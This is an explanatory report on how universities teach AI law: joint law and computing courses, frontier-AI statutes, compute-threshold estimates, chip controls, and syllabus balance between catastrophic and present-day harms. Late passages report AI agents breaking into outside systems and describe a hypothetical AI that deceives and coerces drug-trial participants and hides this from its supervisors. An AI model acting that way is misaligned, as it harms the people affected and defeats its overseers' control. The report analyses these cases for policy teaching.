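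Princeton has no law school, so a course there can't rely on law students for legal knowledge. Henderson (2024) was the only instructor of SPI 352/COS 352, *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy*, and a doctoral student in public policy led discussion groups. Henderson has a law degree and a doctorate and works in both the computer science department and the policy school, which makes it easier to connect the subjects within one class. In the week on discrimination, for example, students ask whether the developer of the model behind a biased hiring tool should also be liable for it. To answer, they need to know what the law prohibits and how much the developer controls.

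| Course | Teachers | Preparation | Mixed teams | Graded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | Law, political philosophy and two in computer science | None | Not required | Three assignments and attendance, or a law paper |
| Virginia, 2025 | Law and computer science | Programming, for computing students | Yes | Team projects 60%, individual work 40% (computing students) |
| Princeton, 2024 | One, trained in both fields | None | None listed | Paper or project 55%, reading responses 25%, participation 20% |
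| Oxford | Law and computer science | A degree course in either field | Yes, in equal numbers | Two essays |
| Pittsburgh, 2019 | Law and language technology | For law students, Python or a willingness to learn it | Yes | Programming, legal writing and a team project |

For future regulators, Stanford's lab is probably the most useful of these assignments, and Virginia's teams are probably the best way to organise the work. None of the five courses requires law students and computing students to design a model evaluation together.

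### What the evaluations found

Oxford has published the most evidence. Its teachers surveyed the 24 students in the first class before and after the course. Janeček and colleagues concluded that the practical project was at least as valuable as the seminars, and probably more so. One law student said the worst part of the coursework was the differences in method, language and culture, which made it hard to agree, but accepted this as part of the training. A computing student said that talking to lawyers prompted "higher-level questions" about code and mathematics.

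Williams and Janeček write that the course successfully addressed the gaps in lawyers' skills that their research identified. The evidence doesn't really support such a strong claim. The teachers evaluated their own course and published selected comments rather than test results, and the students had chosen a heavily oversubscribed course. The comments do suggest that students valued working together, even when it was difficult.

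Sloan, Taylor and Warner, in *Initial Experiences with a CS + Law Introduction to Computer Science*, describe a pilot of a first programming course taught by a computer scientist and a law professor. Initial results suggested that including legal topics could work for teaching computing and help students see why it matters. This is encouraging, but an introductory programming course is very different from a course on AI governance. No one seems to have published an evaluation of the Stanford, Virginia or Princeton courses.

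### Where joint courses run into trouble

Differences between schools' calendars cause problems even within one university. The last two classes of Stanford's course fall in the law school's reading period, when law students prepare for exams, so they don't have to attend. One of those classes is about existential risk and the long-term future of AI. At Virginia, the law school had no classes on 5 December, and the teachers considered holding a session for the computing students alone.

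Grading is harder to fix. Stanford's law school uses an honours and pass scale with a curve that limits how many students can get the top grade, while its partners in computer science give letter grades. Virginia also grades the two groups separately. Separate grading protects students from being compared with classmates who have different training, but it can give teammates different incentives. In a mixed memo group at Stanford, the law student only needs a pass, while 30% of a computing student's grade depends on the same document.

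Workloads can also differ. Stanford's law students write one long paper, due in January, while the other students have three deadlines between October and December. Joint courses take more work to teach, too. The professors who taught NYU Law's joint cybersecurity seminar with the engineering school met and prepared extensively before each class. Oxford's course needs two teachers for every session, who could otherwise teach two ordinary seminars.

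A mixed team can also finish a project without its members learning much from one another. The quickest way to build a legal tool is usually for the computing students to write the code while the law students write about the law. At Virginia, a computing student whose teams earned 90% and whose individual work earned 60% would get 78% overall under the default weights. The individual reflections help, but they count for only 15% of the grade. Oxford avoids this problem by basing grades entirely on individual essays, but a student who does little on the project may then lose no marks.

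Dahl (2015) found that, in an interdisciplinary teaching exercise, teams that worked together in real time produced better work and learned more about working across disciplines. Teachers could therefore reserve class time for joint work instead of leaving students to divide up the tasks and combine their parts just before the deadline. They could also ask the law student to explain the test results and the computing student to explain the legal duty.

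The biggest threat to these courses may be the departure of a teacher. By 2022, Pittsburgh's course had a different technical co-teacher. *Applied Legal Analytics & AI* (Ashley and Savelka, 2022) listed it only under its law school number and no longer mentioned teams of lawyers and engineers. The course survived, but perhaps with a less mixed group of students. At Stanford, Reich also teaches *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change* (Reich and Sahami), another course listed in several departments, so losing Reich would affect both courses.

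Universities often give professors little reason to start such courses. Bestavros, Dogan, Ohm and colleagues (2022) drew on dozens of experts for *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* and found that most joint teaching starts because an individual professor takes an interest. Research across the two fields earns little credit towards tenure, so younger academics are often better off staying in one field. The report recommends appointing people to both departments, with a written agreement on how much they will teach in each.

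## How frontier-model rules and compute policy are taught

Whether a law on frontier developers applies to a company usually depends on how much computing power it used to train a model. Lawyers and officials don't normally calculate that number, so law and computing students can teach each other a lot about this topic. Stanford Law School's autumn 2025 course spent one class on the EU's rules and the next on American ones. Ferraro and Jaffer's students at George Mason read 13 pages of California's law for a class that also covered chatbots, healthcare and deepfakes.

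### Four laws

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the extra duties for providers of such models: notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

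The EU's code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. Stanford assigned the whole 55-page code, along with a six-page summary of the Act and part of an academic book on regulation. A law student would also need to read the Act's articles, because only those are binding.

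California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 has nearly the same definitions as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current version of New York's RAISE Act. Illinois largely modelled SB 315 on those two laws, according to WSGR Data Advisor, and added independent audits. The table shows the position in December 2026.

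| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security above the line | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
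| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits for those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, but framework and audits January 2028 |

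The figures for the EU fines come from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), and those for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, far more than the American fines.

Students who read only summaries of the laws will miss important details. In both California and New York, smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the clause on fines for failing to report names only large frontier developers. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue therefore has to report incidents but isn't subject to that fine if it fails to.

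Summaries can also be wrong or ambiguous. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes penalties as capped at $1 million per violation, but the bill allows $3 million for each violation after the first. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits", while Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own rules may not assess whether those rules make the model safe.

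All three state laws face federal opposition. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that states were still moving to regulate AI six months after the president warned them not to. Ferraro and Jaffer assign SB 53 one week and the president's December 2025 order on a national AI policy the next. Students need to know that an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, although SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

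### Estimating training compute

Students can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

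Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24, operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

A teacher can then ask how much training data would change the answer. The smaller model would cross the EU's threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would cross 10^26 at about 42 trillion. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it can't easily claim to be surprised by the result.

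The formula is harder to apply to real models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The better estimate counts only the 37 billion, because the formula counts operations and unused parameters don't require any. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

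Stanford's students don't read the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which made this formula well known, until almost four weeks after the class on American thresholds. It would make more sense to do the calculation before that class.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and repeated measurement would have been a burden. In the largest ordinary case they knew of, fine-tuning added 14%.

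California and New York count training done after pre-training toward their thresholds of 10^26 operations. This matters for models near the threshold, since one with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would cross it if later training added 14%. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, so the legislators' choice to count later training looks better now than it would have then.

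Later training can improve a model far more than the compute it uses would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that applied to the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, the model could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations but would probably still be below both legal thresholds.

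Law students can also ask whose computing power counts. Suppose a start-up downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it using little computing power. The modified model took more than 10^26 operations in total to train, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The start-up probably isn't a frontier developer, because the other company did most of the computing.

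**Computation at run time.** A model can often give better answers if it works for longer or makes several attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains are limited, because a model may stop improving long before it has used all the extra computing power. A threshold that included run-time computation would also depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know when training begins.

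In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and a 20-billion-parameter student trains on five trillion tokens, including that trillion. The student's training takes another 6 × 10^23 operations. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, generating training data counts, but the total is still only 1.4 × 10^24 unless a regulator also counts the teacher's own training.

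The laws deal with this gap in different ways. The EU can classify a model as high-impact on other evidence, such as benchmark results, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. New York's original 2025 law covered some models distilled from frontier models, but the version that replaced it has no such clause. The New York law does count "material modifications", so a student could try to argue that distillation is a material modification of the teacher model. The developer would reply that the distilled model is a new model, which seems the more natural reading.

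### The dispute over thresholds

For the class on American law, Stanford paired Heim and Koessler with Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The pairing works well because Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler about the laws both papers discuss, and each paper is under 30 pages.

Heim and Koessler's best argument for using training compute in regulation is that developers can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can test the model or count its users. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training needs to know in advance which models matter. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, and would use it only as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve closer examination. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs.

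Hooker's best argument is that a fixed compute threshold can't keep up with the relationship between compute and capability, which changes every year. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

Students who have learned the formula can check how strong this example is. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore took about five times as much computing power, though it is 22 times as large. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the model sizes suggest.

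Later events have supported Hooker's technical argument. Hooker had warned that thresholds did not account for run-time computation, while Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually. In September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler last revised their paper, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model designed to use more computing power on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats improving efficiency as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

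The number of models above the thresholds is also growing. Hooker noted in 2024 that no model in use met the American threshold and that only a handful would meet the EU's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If nobody raises the thresholds, regulators could spend much of their time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

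Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes, for instance to cover a certain percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. But if a law covers the top 10% of models released in a year, a developer can't be sure in January whether its model will be one of them. California chose a fixed threshold with yearly reviews. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them.

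Heim and Koessler's position has held up better on the design of the law. Legislators have kept compute as a filter, and nobody has found another measure that is as easy to check before training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also accepts that thresholds are imprecise but values their simplicity. The biggest remaining gap is probably the lack of coverage for small, capable models from companies with little revenue. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that such models may need another law.

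### Chips and export controls

Governments can also act on the chips that developers need for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons this is practical: large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

Students can use a calculation from Heim and Koessler to relate the number of chips a developer has to the time it needs to reach a compute threshold. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. This shows why an export rule that limits how many chips a buyer gets may delay a large training run without preventing it.

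In autumn 2025, Stanford taught export controls through the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework. The rule, issued that January, would have limited how many advanced chips companies in many countries could buy, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding it. Students had to read a 21-page explanation of the framework, while the one-page notice of its withdrawal was optional. The framework is still worth studying as a design, but the notice should have been required, since a student who skipped it might have thought the rule was in force.

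Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that help someone check or limit its use. For example, a trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This check might reveal that a smuggler has moved the chip to another continent, but it wouldn't show what model the chip is training.

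Stanford assigned a 24-page RAND workshop report on such mechanisms in a class whose other readings were mostly about energy and the environment. George Mason's course has no class on chips. Students at either school would probably need a separate course to learn enough to draft an export rule.

### Comparing a company's promises with the law

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead of compute thresholds. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should only be used to identify models for closer scrutiny, while capability and risk thresholds can help decide whether a company may go ahead. For its class on company governance, Stanford assigned Anthropic's announcement of an updated framework and an article on whether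 such frameworks can do enough.

SB 53 connects compute thresholds with capability thresholds. Once a large developer has crossed the compute threshold, it must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities. Neither Stanford's syllabus nor George Mason's lists an exercise that compares a company's framework with these requirements, but a teacher could easily build one from the two courses' readings.

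The class would start with the list of ten topics and find the sentences in the framework that address each one. The table shows three examples for an invented company.

| Topic in SB 53 | The company's framework | What students should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Extra safeguards apply if a model gives "meaningful help" with biological weapons | No test or score shows what "meaningful" means |
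| Assessment by third parties | The company "may consult outside experts where appropriate" | This describes an approach but promises nothing |
| Risks from internal use | The company tests models before public release | Models that only employees use may go untested |

The company probably complies on the use of third parties, since SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" that topic and a vague approach may be enough. The gap on internal use is harder to defend because the law lists that topic separately.

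Students could then apply New York's version, which requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" almost the same topics. That wording makes "where appropriate" look much weaker. The EU's Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, not just to describe how it approaches evaluation.

Half the class could finish by redrafting the framework as the company's lawyers, and the other half as advisers to the attorney general. The advisers will want a firm promise, such as an outside test before every release. The lawyers should resist, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a company that promises less risks fewer fines. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Students would learn that requiring developers to publish their promises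 doesn't ensure that the promises are good.

### When the law changes during the term

New York's RAISE Act shows how quickly a reading can go out of date. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers introduced a replacement in early January. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, the replacement passed the second chamber on 11 March and the governor signed it on 27 March. Ferraro and Jaffer had scheduled their first class on state AI laws for 30 March. They hadn't assigned the RAISE Act, but a teacher who had assigned it for that day would have had only a weekend to change the reading.

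Teachers mostly deal with this by warning students, as Ferraro and Jaffer do, and some also set a deadline for changing the readings. Stanford Law School's readings could change until two weeks before a class. Stanford's STS 14/CS 134, a separate AI governance course from winter 2025, had the same limit, and students were asked to check the online schedule instead of a printed copy.

Two weeks is fair to students but slow for this subject. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and STS 14/CS 134 held a class on DeepSeek as a governance case study on 31 January. It is the only class in the ten-week schedule without a summary, so the teachers probably added it late. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, so the case also gave students an example of a capable model trained with less computing power than the EU's threshold.

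The old version of a law can still be useful for teaching after the law changes. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the first RAISE Act covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Under the new version, the heaviest duties depend on revenue. A start-up that spent $120 million on training and earned $50 million would have had the main duties under the first version but now avoids most of them. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for $90 million would not have been covered by the first version but counts as a large frontier developer under the second. Students can work out who gained from the change and ask whether lawmakers intended that result.

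Exams need a fixed version of the law, especially where students can't go online to check for recent changes, as at George Mason. A teacher could make the version clear by printing each statute's date on the exam. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page gives the date of the latest revision, 3 April 2026, and the date the law takes effect.

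## Catastrophic risk and present-day harms in the syllabus

The frontier laws in California and New York deal mainly with catastrophic risk, but many courses on AI law spend more time on present-day harms. Teachers disagree about the right balance. Measuring the balance first helps, because a course description can mention both subjects without showing how much time each gets.

### Counting sessions and pages

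A simple way to compare courses is to label each session "catastrophic", "present-day" or "general" according to the harm it mainly concerns. "Catastrophic" includes arguments that people exaggerate the largest risks, and "present-day" includes copyright infringement as well as harms such as discrimination. "General" covers sessions that fit neither label, such as those on the technology, a group of laws or an institution. The coder then counts the sessions and required pages under each label, ignoring optional readings and counting repeated texts only once.

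The table applies this method to the Stanford and George Mason courses and to Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, which describes a seminar on AI safety governance for people with or without legal training. The readings suggest the seminar ran in 2025. The count leaves out the seminar's last three weeks, which cover research methods.

| Course | Catastrophic | Present-day | General | Pages (catastrophic / present-day / general) |
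|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, autumn 2025 | 2 of 20 | 7 | 11 | 306 / 935 / 1,347 |
| George Mason, spring 2026 | 1 of 13 | 5 | 7 | 35 / 231 / 234 |
| ILINA, 2025 | 1 of 9 | 0 | 8 | Mostly not stated |

The page totals omit readings without a stated length, including everything for Stanford's class on countries outside the United States and Europe.

Stanford Law School's two sessions on catastrophic risk are the first and twentieth lectures. The first requires *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. It also requires *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. The twentieth covers existential risk alongside ethics, AI in science and a short story by Ursula Le Guin. Of the at least 174 pages of reading for that lecture, only 13 review the evidence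 for existential risk.

One could also fairly count the classes on American law and national security under catastrophic risk, since they deal with compute thresholds and misuse. That category would then have four sessions and 640 pages, a quarter of the total.

For law students, who can skip the last two lectures, catastrophic risk is the main subject of one session out of 18 and about 5% of the pages. That session comes before the lecture on how the models work, so students without a technical background will find it hard to judge which of the two forecasts is more plausible.

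In Ferraro and Jaffer's course at George Mason, the session classified as catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. It is classified this way because 18 of its 35 pages are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two of the five classes on present-day harms are about whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. A coder who excluded copyright disputes from this category would count three classes and 133 pages.

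No class at George Mason is mainly about loss of control. The reading closest to the topic is "The Killer AI That Wasn't", a seven-page article about a widely repeated story of a military drone turning on its operator in a simulation that never took place.

The ILINA result shows the main weakness of the method. Abungu introduces the seminar by saying that AI could pose catastrophic risks to human safety, yet only the third week is directly about whether it does. The weeks on company safety policies, the evidence needed for stricter rules, and compute all follow from that concern. Labelling sessions by purpose would raise the count of catastrophic-risk sessions from one to at least four. The same change could move George Mason's class on state laws into the present-day column, because more than half of its reading is a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination.

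### Three course designs

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, designed the course in Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* and published it for other teachers to adapt. The syllabus is undated but seems to come from around 2023. The course starts with the catastrophes AI could cause without enough regulation, then covers specific threats, and ends with what lawyers can do about them. Its stated aim is to train "AI emergency planners", and it requires no prior knowledge of AI.

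An AI safety project makes up 60% of the grade. For it, students review research from several disciplines (15%), write a memo to an official who could act on their proposal (30%) and pitch the idea in ten minutes (15%). Another 25% comes from exercises in which they work out what makes a threat more likely, who could change that, and which laws would help or stop them. Participation and a short news briefing make up the rest. The project can address a short-term risk, so a student could spend most of it on biased hiring software.

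In *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, written later, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Frazier says he once thought reducing catastrophic risk was the most important regulatory issue but now worries more that people will miss out on AI's benefits. He gives three reasons: he learned about uses such as restoring a paralysed woman's voice, read research suggesting that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, and came to see lawyers as a frequent obstacle to progress.

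Kevin Frazier now leads the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas and is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, according to Stanford Law School's *Kevin Frazier*. In May 2026 he argued that being pro-AI doesn't mean being pro-recklessness, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. The template is still useful for its assignments, but teachers shouldn't present it as his current view.

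A newer course at Harvard is closer to the template's original aim. Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught "Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies" in autumn 2025, and Harvard Law School reports that they plan to offer it again. Lessig distinguishes between the threat of people using AI for terrible purposes, such as bioweapons, and the "runaway threat" of systems that humans can't control. The students study cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance and governments' crisis powers. Studying crisis powers matters because an official who first reads an emergency statute during an emergency may act too late or go beyond the law. One student became particularly interested in convincing AI forgeries, which are a problem even without a catastrophe.

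A second course design teaches the dispute itself. Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a spring course, also called the AI Triad, about three groups. Accelerationists expect AI to improve life dramatically. "Safetyists" worry about catastrophic or existential risks. Sceptics doubt that AI will be so transformative and want to focus on existing problems such as bias. After an intensive technical introduction, students hear guests from each group, compare their assumptions and decide which interventions they would support. The course has no exam, and a research paper is optional.

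Students have to apply, and the teachers prefer those who have already taken a course on technology. This should improve the discussions, but it also means the course mostly reaches people who already know something about the dispute.

The three groups leave no obvious place for someone who expects AI to be useful but not revolutionary. Curl's *AI Policy and the Legal System*, a set of slides from Harvard Law School, improves on them by adding "normalists" and sorting people by whether they think AI is good or bad and whether they think it resembles the internet or has no precedent.

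The choice of guests can also make such a course less balanced. The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* page lists five talks in a related speaker series, including some on catastrophic risk, litigation for safe AI and policy at the frontier. None of the titles is about bias or another present-day harm, though the guests in the course itself may have been more balanced.

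The most common design is probably a survey course that gives catastrophic risk one session, often late in the term. Examples include Stanford's twentieth lecture and the week on long-term risks and superintelligence in the Harris School's ethics course. A late session lets students use what they have learned about law and technology, but it is the easiest one to cut when the course falls behind.

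Some courses don't seem to cover catastrophic risk at all. Texas Law organises its course around consumer protection, competition and content moderation. Columbia Law School's *S. Law and AI* lists fairness, explainable AI and privacy among its subjects. Duke Law School's *553 Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy* was about mental privacy, cognitive autonomy and wellbeing in spring 2026, though its theme changes each semester. DPI-685 at the Harvard Kennedy School, by contrast, covers both catastrophic risk and present-day harms.

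### The case for each emphasis

The case for putting catastrophic risk at the centre of the syllabus starts with severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people is as bad, on average, as killing a thousand people for certain, and a company bankrupted by a disaster can't compensate the victims. Catastrophic risk is also neglected, because few clients pay for advice about a disaster that hasn't happened, while companies and newspapers already pay lawyers to work on copyright and discrimination. Jonathan Zittrain, who helped plan Lessig and Goldsmith's course, told Harvard Law School that many of the hardest questions about AI "aren't owned by anyone right now." New statutes also name catastrophic risk, so some lawyers now have to advise on it.

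The argument for teaching present-day harms starts with people who have already suffered them. George Mason's students read about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because of a false facial recognition match. Two older government scandals are even better teaching cases, although neither George Mason nor Stanford assigns a reading devoted to either.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their earnings over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. The calculation gives them an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. The government then demanded repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. It did this to hundreds of thousands of people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme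 in 2023.

In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, partly because English law presumed that computers were working properly unless someone showed otherwise. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

Although neither system was AI in the modern sense, students can learn from both cases to ask who has to prove that a computer is wrong, who can see the evidence, and which official had the power to stop the system. They can apply existing law to these questions, such as judicial review and the rules of evidence. A government that can't correct a simple averaging formula is also unlikely to manage a much more capable system well.

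Teachers who prefer to teach the disagreement can point out that experts disagree and that graduates will have to advise people on every side. A student who learns only one view may struggle when the evidence changes. Frazier's own change of mind took only a few years. However, students may treat the dispute as a choice between three personalities instead of checking which claims the evidence supports. Discussing worldviews also leaves less time for reading statutes.

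A reasonable compromise for most survey courses would be to teach present-day harms first and then spend at least two sessions on catastrophic risk, one on the evidence and one on the law. Two sessions would be a small share of the term, but enough for students to read the arguments on both sides before they apply a statute.

### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute is about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. ILINA spends a week on this question and on who should bear the burden of proof. ILINA and Stanford Law School both assign "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", which warns that demanding strong evidence before regulating can delay the rules that would produce that evidence. Stanford also assigns a short proposal for evidence-based policy, so its students can compare the two.

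In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal. Because these systems belonged to outsiders, the break-ins make it much harder to call loss of control purely speculative. But the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, and an agent that breaks into a website may be far from able to resist people who want to shut it down. The break-ins are also present-day harms with identifiable victims. A teacher could use them in a session on catastrophic risk or one on present-day harms, which suggests that the two subjects overlap more than most syllabi imply.

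People also disagree about whether existing law is enough. The owner of a hacked system can already sue under computer intrusion and negligence law, although the classroom case of the hotel shows how such claims can fail. Neither specifies what a developer must test before release. New York and Illinois responded to that gap in 2026 by imposing duties on frontier developers, which strengthens the case for teaching catastrophic risk. However, these laws apply directly to only a few companies, and far more graduates will work for agencies, employers and hospitals that use AI to make decisions about people.

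Accelerationists disagree with both sides about how much harm caution does. Frazier acknowledges the concern about unlikely disasters but thinks people who raise it misjudge the trade-offs. He argues that many proposed safety rules would do definite harm now, such as slowing medical research, to prevent speculative harm later. The argument is strongest against rules that would delay useful products. Many of his examples, such as tools for surgeons and conservation groups, could well involve systems that frontier laws don't cover. The delay of a cure is also a prediction, so students should ask for evidence about it as well as about the disaster.

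### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has written one of the best-known proposals for using existing legal tools against catastrophic risk. He presented it in the speaker series listed on the AI Triad's course page, but it isn't on the Stanford or George Mason reading list.

Courts normally make someone who causes harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying encourages care. This doesn't work for the largest disasters, because the company responsible would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (payments on top of compensation) when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

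Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example. An AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in ordinary compensation. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

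0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

The result depends heavily on the jury's estimate. If the jury put the chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these numbers. Weil accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, if only implicitly. A jury would at least know how the system had failed.

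Students can also ask how likely the smaller accident was. Suppose only one in ten systems this dangerous would cause such an accident and lead to a successful lawsuit. A developer would then pay $200 million on average, not $2 billion. To make the developer bear the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion each time, which might bankrupt the company and bring back the original problem. Weil concedes that the approach works poorly if these warning accidents are unlikely.

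There are legal obstacles too. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, but the limit on the size of awards comes partly from the constitutional right to due process, which an ordinary statute can't override. Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges. He would also add strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk couldn't release the model.

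Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the punitive damages would change developers' behaviour much. The damages would be unprecedented, accidents that reliably signal a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and courts' estimates would vary widely. A developer facing such unpredictable damages might consider lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures.

Trout instead proposes a government insurance programme in which developers above a compute threshold pay a fee before each training run. To set the fee, the government would survey experts about the risk and pay more for answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. If they expected 10% of the group to choose "one in a thousand" and 30% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, this rewards honest answers when most of the other experts are honest too. A developer would know the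 fee in advance, which is an advantage over Weil's plan. But the experts would have to estimate the danger before anyone had trained the model, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

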